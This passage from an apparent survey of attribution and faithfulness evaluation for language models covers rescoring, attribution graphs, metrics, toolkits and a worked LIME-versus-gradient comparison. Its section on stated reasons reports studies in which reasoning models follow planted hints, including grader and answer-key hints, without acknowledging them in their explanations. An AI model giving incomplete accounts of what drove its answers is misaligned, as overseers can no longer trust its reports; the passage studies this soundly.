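Rescoring can still underestimate a word's effect when the answer repeats itself. If the model had written "Le chien est noir, tout noir", the second "noir" would probably stay likely without "black" in the prompt, because the first "noir" would still be in the model's input.

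Users of commercial models often can't rescore an answer, because the service returns only text. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to identify which prompt sentences led to a given sentence of an answer, without access to the model's internals. They tested it on biographies that language models wrote from lists of facts. The table shows how much better the model preserved the target sentence when it saw only the selected facts than when it saw only the others. When the model wrote a new biography, a second model judged whether it supported the original sentence.

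| How the facts were selected (Llama) | New text | Original sentence rescored |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| LIME, using only generated text | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.180 |

The trained network does better than simple word matching on new text but much worse on rescoring. Rezaee and colleagues prefer the test on new text, partly because rescoring favours facts that share wording with the answer. But when a model copies a name or a date from a list of facts, the copied fact does influence the sentence, so rescoring seems the better test of where that particular sentence came from.

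The results also depend on how many facts a method selects. Random selection scored well below zero, presumably because it picked few facts. Keeping one fact out of fifteen preserves little of the biography, and removing one changes little. A method that selects more facts therefore has an advantage even if its choices are no better.

### Credit that passes through earlier words

Holding the earlier words fixed hides some of the prompt's influence. The model writes "noir" and not the feminine "noire" because "chien" is masculine, and it wrote "chien" because the prompt contains "dog". An explanation that holds "chien" fixed misses this indirect effect of "dog" on "noir".

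*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* proposes a method called CAGE to trace such effects. It scores the influence of all earlier text on each generated token, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest to add up to 1. It then passes the credit of each generated token back to whatever influenced that token. Suppose "noir" draws 0.5 from "black", 0.1 from "dog" and 0.4 from "chien", while "chien" draws 0.9 from "dog" and 0.1 from "The". The total credit of "dog" for "noir" is then

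$$0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.46$$

instead of 0.1, and "black" keeps its 0.5. If a matrix $A$ holds all the direct shares, the total influence is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ covers direct links, $A^2$ covers paths through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum ends because influence only runs forwards in the text.

The experiments scored whole sentences, using four language models and five attribution methods. Each method ran once with only the direct links from the prompt and once with CAGE. In one test, the models solved arithmetic problems with the distractor "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. With CAGE, the methods identified the real sentences better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. They also did better with CAGE in all 80 deletion tests in the main results, with average gains of 11% on one group of tasks and 16%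 on the other.

The 40% gain is weaker evidence than it looks. The measure, attribution coverage, counts a real sentence as found if its share of the credit is between half and one and a half times an equal split among the real sentences. With three real sentences and two distractors, any share from 0.17 to 0.5 counts. An explanation that gave all five sentences 0.2 would get a perfect score, even though it doesn't distinguish real sentences from distractors. And if a model relied mostly on one sentence, a faithful explanation would score lower. CAGE adds up credit over many paths, which may spread it more evenly, so some of its gain may come from this flaw.

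The deletion tests don't have this flaw, but they replace sentences with end-of-text tokens, which rarely appear in the middle of a prompt. Some of the attribution methods use the same replacement to compute their scores, which gives them an advantage on these tests. They have this advantage both with and without CAGE, so the comparison between the two is still fairly even.

Setting negative scores to zero also prevents CAGE from showing that a sentence counted against an answer. The paper's justification is that negative scores can cancel out or grow unstable as they pass along the paths. Because CAGE scales the scores to add up to 1, the prompt always receives full credit for an answer, even one the model could have given without it.

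### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the prompt includes a passage saying it is Paris. Without the passage, the model will almost certainly still write "Paris", because it learned the fact in training. A deletion test would therefore give the passage a score near zero, as it would an irrelevant passage about football. A lender's model hasn't learned an applicant's income in training, so if a tester replaces her income with the average, the model can infer the real figure only from her other columns.

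*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested this by further training each of three language models on one set of cybersecurity documents and withholding another set. For each of 1,987 questions, the researchers built a context from three passages used in the extra training and three that were not. They applied four context attribution methods to each model before and after that training.

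The measure used to compare the rankings gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. Agreement averaged between 0.34 and 0.56, depending on the method and model. Two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.33, so in the worst cases the extra training left almost nothing of the original order. Part of the change may be noise, since at least one of the methods estimates its scores from random removals.

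The paper treats this instability as a fault because a passage supports the answer whether or not the model knows its content. That is a fair objection if the user wants to find supporting evidence. But if the user wants to know what the model relied on, the change in ranking may be accurate, since the model may have needed the familiar passages less after the extra training.

The second experiment is harder to dispute. The researchers used each method's scores to guess whether a passage contained familiar or new knowledge. The best method was right 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. These guesses depend on the rule that converts the scores, but the results stayed close to chance for the two models where the researchers tried every cut-off. A user therefore can't tell from a low score whether a passage was irrelevant or already known to the model.

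Standard tests can't reveal the problem because they also work by removing passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method scored as high as 0.97 on one set of questions for predicting the effects of removal, but it could not distinguish the two kinds of passage. The paper's setup is also limited, because brief extra training on a few documents may not store knowledge in the same way as the original training, in which a fact may have appeared thousands of times.

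Rezaee and colleagues also suspect that stored knowledge influenced their biographies. After they removed the facts their network had selected, the new text still scored an average of 0.512 for Llama and 0.572 for Gemma for supporting the target sentence. They attribute this to the models' memory, but it could also result from the scoring, which allowed only support or contradiction and dropped the option "neither". A biography that never mentions the fact could therefore score around 0.5 even if the model did not draw on memory.

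### Reasons stated in words

Many language models also explain their answers in words. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before they answer. This text contains no scores to rank, so testers usually change the input in a known way and check whether the explanation mentions the change. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the tester adds a random adjective to a noun or an adverb to a verb. If the prediction changes and the explanation doesn't mention the added word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

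*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Twelve models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. For the five kinds of hint that added text to the question, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young checked in two ways whether the chain of thought in these cases acknowledged the hint. One used the language model Claude Sonnet 4, and the other used a search for telltale phrases, with a panel of three language models for unclear cases.

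| Hint | Acknowledged, by Sonnet | Acknowledged, by search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
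| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Sonnet's judgement, the rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. The choice of judge made a large difference. The search accepted any mention of the professor, while Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under one judge and seventh under the other, so the experiment doesn't give a reliable ranking.

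The absolute rates are also uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in this experiment but 39% in an earlier study. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Which text a tester reads also matters. A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from twelve models and found that the hint was acknowledged only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases and nowhere in 11.8%. People who see only the final answer would miss most of these influences.

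The experiment gives good evidence that models' explanations often omit something that changed the answer. A few of the explanations that omit the hint may still be faithful, because Young ran each question only once with each hint and once without. A model whose answers vary between runs could have switched to the hinted answer by chance.

The results don't show that the reasons a model did give were false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. They replaced chains of thought that had failed a hint test with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the models had used what they wrote. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests one way a model could use its written reasoning and still omit the hint. The hint might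 slightly bias many steps without appearing in any of them.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from a small Gemma model mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that a single explanation is often incomplete. But if each explanation independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

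$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

Someone who reads a single explanation would still usually miss the hint. With two other kinds of hint, more samples made little difference.

Planted hints are also a narrow test, because the tester chooses both the cue and the answer it suggests. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations instead. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program with a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. This is strong evidence that the names misled the model. The edited program is also just as natural as the original.

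Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the effect of such edits, much as Hase and Bansal did with film reviews. An explanation that attributes the mistake to the parameter names passes if it leads the reader to expect that changing the names will remove the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviours that clean edits could explain, so their results may not apply to behaviour with many small causes.

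One study trained two language models to explain their own behaviour in words, then gave the explanations to other models, which had to predict how edits would affect that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

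## How should an evaluation for text be designed?

Different tests on text often favour different attribution methods, which makes it harder for a developer to choose one. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared four explanations of a model's verdict on one sentence from a film review. LIME came last on sufficiency but first on another common measure, the share of top-ranked words a tester must remove to change the prediction. Another of the four methods, which deletes one word at a time, came first on sufficiency and last on the other measure.

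### Do the tests agree on the best method?

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared nine explanation methods on five properties. The methods were applied to BERT, an LSTM and a CNN (a network that detects patterns in short runs of words), each trained on sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets from five random seeds. The first three properties were faithfulness, measured by masking more and more of the top-ranked tokens, agreement with human highlights, and how well the token scores indicate the model's confidence. The other two were forms of consistency, which require explanations to be similar when two copies of a model have similar internal activity on the same text, or when one model has similar activity on two texts.

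No method was best on every property. Gradient methods did best on faithfulness. LIME, sampled Shapley values and replacing one word at a time best revealed the model's confidence, as expected, since all three compute their scores from changes in confidence. The table gives the average over all five properties for BERT, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Explanation | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
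|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Replacing one word with zeros | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

A different method ranks first on each dataset. On film reviews, random scores beat four of the nine methods. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that length is the cause, since the reviews average 835 tokens and the other texts average fewer than 30. The average score is also a poor guide for someone who cares only about faithfulness, because it gives agreement with people the same weight as faithfulness.

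To find out which measure to trust, Chan and colleagues took 8,000 pairs of explanations for each dataset and model. Each pair had one from a real method and one random explanation. They counted how often each measure gave the real one the better score.

| Measure | BERT | CNN | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with confidence as words return | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
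| Correlation of scores with the effect of removal | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last measure does so badly because its result can only be yes or no. For most pairs the result is no for both explanations, and a tie counts as a failure.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which take little compute and rank near the top. But two of the methods that supplied the real explanations work by removing words, which probably helps measures that do the same. They also prove that if a real explanation has up to a 10% chance of being less faithful than a random one, the percentages can be wrong by up to 10 points, which is much more than the differences among the top three measures.

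*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies Chan and colleagues' approach to explanations in words but uses edited models to separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Using edited models is better than assuming that any real method beats chance.

Later work on images supports the suspicion about shared mechanisms. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that measures of faithfulness disagree most when one of them works the same way as the explanation method, for example when a test that covers up pixels is used to score a method that also covers up pixels.

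### Comparing scores between models

Even a single measure can mislead when the explanations come from different models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models of four features:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

The models $f_1$ and $f_2$ both output 1 when every feature is 1, and the correct ranking of features is known for each. If a tester removes the features of $f_1$ in that order, the output has fallen by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after successive steps, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$, the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations rank the features correctly, but the second gets a better comprehensiveness score because $f_2$ relies mostly on one feature.

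Interactions can widen the gap. In another of their examples, one model needs only one feature from each of two pairs, just as either "superb" or "wonderful" might be enough for a classifier. Explanations of this model can score from 0.325 to 0.6. Explanations of a second model, which needs both features of each pair, can score from 0.65 to 0.925, so the worst explanation of the second model scores higher than the best explanation of the first.

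The remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could get for that model and text, then rescale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{C - C_{\min}}{C_{\max} - C_{\min}}$$

Both linear models then score 1. Correcting for the model's response to a blank input, as Zhao and Aletras do, would not help here, because both models' outputs fall from 1 to 0 when the whole input is removed. Random rankings average exactly 0.5 for a linear model, so a normalised score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

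On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a raw score of 0.25 is close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Across five datasets, normalising generally changed the order of models more than the order of explanation methods. On AG News, for example, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Edin and colleagues call this pattern consistent, although for sufficiency on SNLI, normalising changed the order of methods more (1.00 for models, 0.86 for methods).

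At least eleven studies have compared raw scores between models, including Hase, Xie and Bansal's work on training with incomplete texts. Atanasova and colleagues found that explanations were usually most faithful for the CNN, and they suggest that a simple network is easier to explain. Their finding has a similar weakness, because the CNN may just react more strongly to masked words.

Finding the limits takes many model runs, because the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the length of the text. Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up an order one word at a time and keeps only the few most promising candidates at each step. This took about a minute for a BERT input of 100 features and ten minutes for 512 tokens. Keeping five candidates was enough for most datasets, but AG News needed 1,000.

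### What the toolkits cover

Evaluators can use a toolkit instead of programming all this themselves, but most toolkits are incomplete for text. Dhaini and colleagues point out that Quantus and BEExAI, which handle several types of data, have no measures designed for text. Captum offers 22 attribution methods but only two measures. Inseq explains models that generate text but has no built-in measures. Ferret came closest to being complete, with five methods and six measures, but its deletion tests remove whole tokens.

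*EvalxNLP* includes eight explanation methods, one of which is a version of SHAP that scores interactions. It also includes Zhao and Aletras's soft deletion tests, three measures of overlap with human highlights, two measures of complexity and three human-annotated datasets. On film reviews, DeepLIFT gave the most faithful explanations overall, Integrated Gradients the simplest and SHAP the most plausible. The toolkit covers only classification and has no built-in test for stability or for whether explanations detect a planted shortcut.

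Text length affects even the complexity measure. If $p_i$ is word $i$'s share of the total score, ignoring signs, the toolkit calculates the entropy

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

This measure is 0 when one word gets all the credit, and $\ln n$ when $n$ words share it equally. The maximum is therefore 3.0 for a 20-word text and 5.3 for a 200-word text, so explanations of long texts tend to look more complex. In a table with a fixed set of columns, the maximum is the same for every row.

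### A checklist for reporting

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using attribution scores should report. The first three specify the question: the model and output, the features, and the baseline. The next four specify the method: how it represents a missing feature, its path or sampling plan, its mathematical guarantees, and its approximation error. The last three cover the evidence: a check that the scores change when the model's weights are randomized, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known problems.

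Their example for a table is short. The text column shows what a sentiment classifier would need for the items that differ most.

| Item | Their credit-risk model | A sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 14 columns | Tokens or words, and how to merge scores over dimensions and word pieces |
| Baseline | 1,000 rows of training data | Mask, padding or zeros |
| Missing features | Values from those rows | The replacement rule |
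| Approximation | None, the calculation is exact | Number of steps or altered texts, and variation between runs |
| Known problems | Income and debt-to-income ratio correlate at 0.71 | Unnatural input, redundant words, interactions |

Sarpong and Commey's checklist is useful but not sufficient, because it doesn't require a comparison with random scores, more than one trained model or separate results by length. It is also easy to follow only in part. It asks for at least one measure of stability, but they report none in their own credit example.

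### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer has a BERT model that classifies film reviews, and she suspects that it relies on ratings like "3 out of 10" rather than on the rest of the review. She wants to know whether LIME or the L2 norm of the gradient would better reveal this.

Before running anything, the evaluator writes down the explanation's purpose, which here is to find the few words that decide a prediction. She then can't choose a measure afterwards because it favours the method she likes. Shanklin and colleagues break a measure of faithfulness into three choices: which altered inputs to use, what counts as a good response, and how to combine the results. They argue that the setting has to justify each choice. When they examined a US bank's procedure for selecting the reasons in a credit notice, the setting supported some of its choices and left others open. An evaluation for tabular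 models needs a stated purpose just as much.

Both methods explain the log-odds of the predicted class, and the deletion test measures changes in the same quantity. Otherwise one method could score worse just because it explained a different quantity. When the probability is already near 1, deleting either of two words that strongly support the class barely changes it, so each word looks unimportant. Using log-odds avoids this problem, which also occurs with tabular classifiers.

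The evaluator scores whole words. LIME does this directly, and for the gradient she takes the L2 norm over all the dimensions of all a word's pieces. For example, two pieces with norms of 0.3 and 0.4 give the word a score of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. She also ignores the signs of LIME's scores, because the norm is never negative and LIME could otherwise gain an advantage by removing only words that support the prediction. These rules keep the comparison from depending on how each method formats its scores. In a table, she would need to merge scores only for categorical features encoded as several columns, though signs would still matter.

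**Replacement rule.** She uses two rules, the mask token and words drawn from other reviews, because words can seem important only because removing them damaged the text. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested seven language models by keeping the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleting the rest or replacing them with tokens from other texts. For a small Llama model on sentence pairs, attention weights beat 86% of random selections under deletion but only 43% under replacement. For the same model on long film reviews, they beat 71% under deletion and 92% under replacement. Changing the rule moved 5 of 28 results across the paper's threshold for positive evidence.

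If she runs LIME with mask tokens, the first rule gives LIME an advantage, which the second rule helps to check. Retraining the classifier on incomplete reviews would give cleaner results, but they would apply to a different model. A tabular test should also compare two rules, such as replacing a value with the column average and replacing it with a value predicted from the other columns.

**Random baseline.** For each review, she draws 50 random sets of words, with the same number of words and tokens as the explanation's set, and records how many the explanation beats. Otherwise, she could mistake the harm from deleting any words for evidence that the explanation is faithful. Basu and Chakraborty found that explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 English deletion tests, although half of those results were between 45% and 50% and some may be due to chance.

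They describe beating 46 of 50 random sets as strong evidence of faithfulness. For a single review it isn't, because by their own formula the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + 4}{50 + 1} \approx 0.10$$

The average over hundreds of reviews is much more informative.

Comparing an explanation with random sets doesn't rule out a fixed bias, such as always favouring the first few words. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) looks for such biases in a setting where neither words nor positions should give the model any information about the class. The developer can add a second baseline that gives each position the score it received in another review of similar length. If the real explanation doesn't beat this baseline, its ranking may reflect position more than content. A table also needs random scores, but its second baseline would be each column's average score, to test whether an explanation captures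 anything specific to one applicant.

She trains four more classifiers that differ from the original only in their random seed, so that she doesn't mistake a quirk of one model for a strength of the method. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win on all five models about 6% of the time ($2 \times 0.5^5$).

She normalises the deletion scores before averaging them over models, since even a new seed can change the limits. At a minute per review, normalising the scores for 500 reviews and five models would take about 42 hours for each replacement rule, so she might normalise them for only 100 random reviews. Evaluations on tables need several models too, but training and normalising are usually much faster. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP on sets of tabular models and found that one faithfulness score ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 on house prices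 and from 0.20 to 0.35 on wine quality, compared with about 0 for random scores.

Deletion tests may favour LIME because it also works by deleting words, so she also needs a test with a known answer. She trains five more models on reviews with a planted cue, two new tokens that determine the label only when both are present, much like a number followed by "out of 10". She confirms that the cue determines the models' predictions even when it contradicts the rest of the review, and that neither token has an effect alone. Then she measures how many of the cue's tokens each method ranks in its top two. She could plant a column in a table just as easily, but for a tabular model she could often calculate the correct scores instead.

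The evaluator reports results for short, medium and long reviews separately. The top 10% of words is 2 words in a 20-word review and 80 in an 800-word one, so a single average would mix very different tasks. She leaves out reviews longer than BERT's limit of 512 tokens, since the model can't have used words past that limit. This breakdown is unnecessary for a table with a fixed set of columns.

**Uncertainty.** She calculates the difference between the two methods for each review, which removes the variation they share. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.35 over 500 reviews, the 95% margin is

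$$1.96 \times \frac{0.35}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.03$$

Five models tested on the same 500 reviews don't provide 2,500 independent results. The evaluator therefore averages over the models before calculating the margin of error, and also lists each model's result separately. Because LIME depends on random sampling, she repeats it to see how much its scores vary. An evaluation on tabular data needs the same margins of error.

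### When the results are split

Suppose she gets these invented results, with comprehensiveness on the normalised scale:

| Test | Random | LIME | Gradient norm | LIME's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, mask token | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Comprehensiveness, words from other reviews | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 ± 0.03 |
| Share of the planted cue found | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.91 | −0.19 ± 0.05 |

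Averaging these into one score would be a mistake. The gradient norm would score highest, but mainly because the methods differ more on the cue test than on the deletion tests, and a different weighting could reverse the result.

Sarpong and Commey suggest first ruling out simpler causes of disagreement between methods. The methods in this example already explain the same output and use the same unit, but LIME may have used too few altered reviews. The evaluator should rerun it with ten times as many to see whether it finds more of the cue.

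She can also run the deletion test on the models with the planted cue, where she knows which tokens should rank first. If LIME gets a higher comprehensiveness score there while still missing part of the cue, the test is measuring something other than whether an explanation finds the right tokens. If the gradient norm scores higher on both tests, the tests agree on those models, and the conflicting results probably come from differences between the models. The ordinary classifiers may rely on many scattered words, which LIME might rank better than it ranks a two-part cue.

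If the split remains, she should report all three rows with their margins and draw a conclusion only for her purpose. LIME was better at finding words whose masking changes the output, but its lead almost disappeared under the second replacement rule. The gradient norm was clearly better at finding a two-token cue in the same kind of model, so she should use it to look for ratings. When it highlights "3 out of 10" in a real review, she can change the 3 to an 8 and see whether the verdict changes. Someone who wants to predict the effect of masking words could reasonably choose LIME from the same table.
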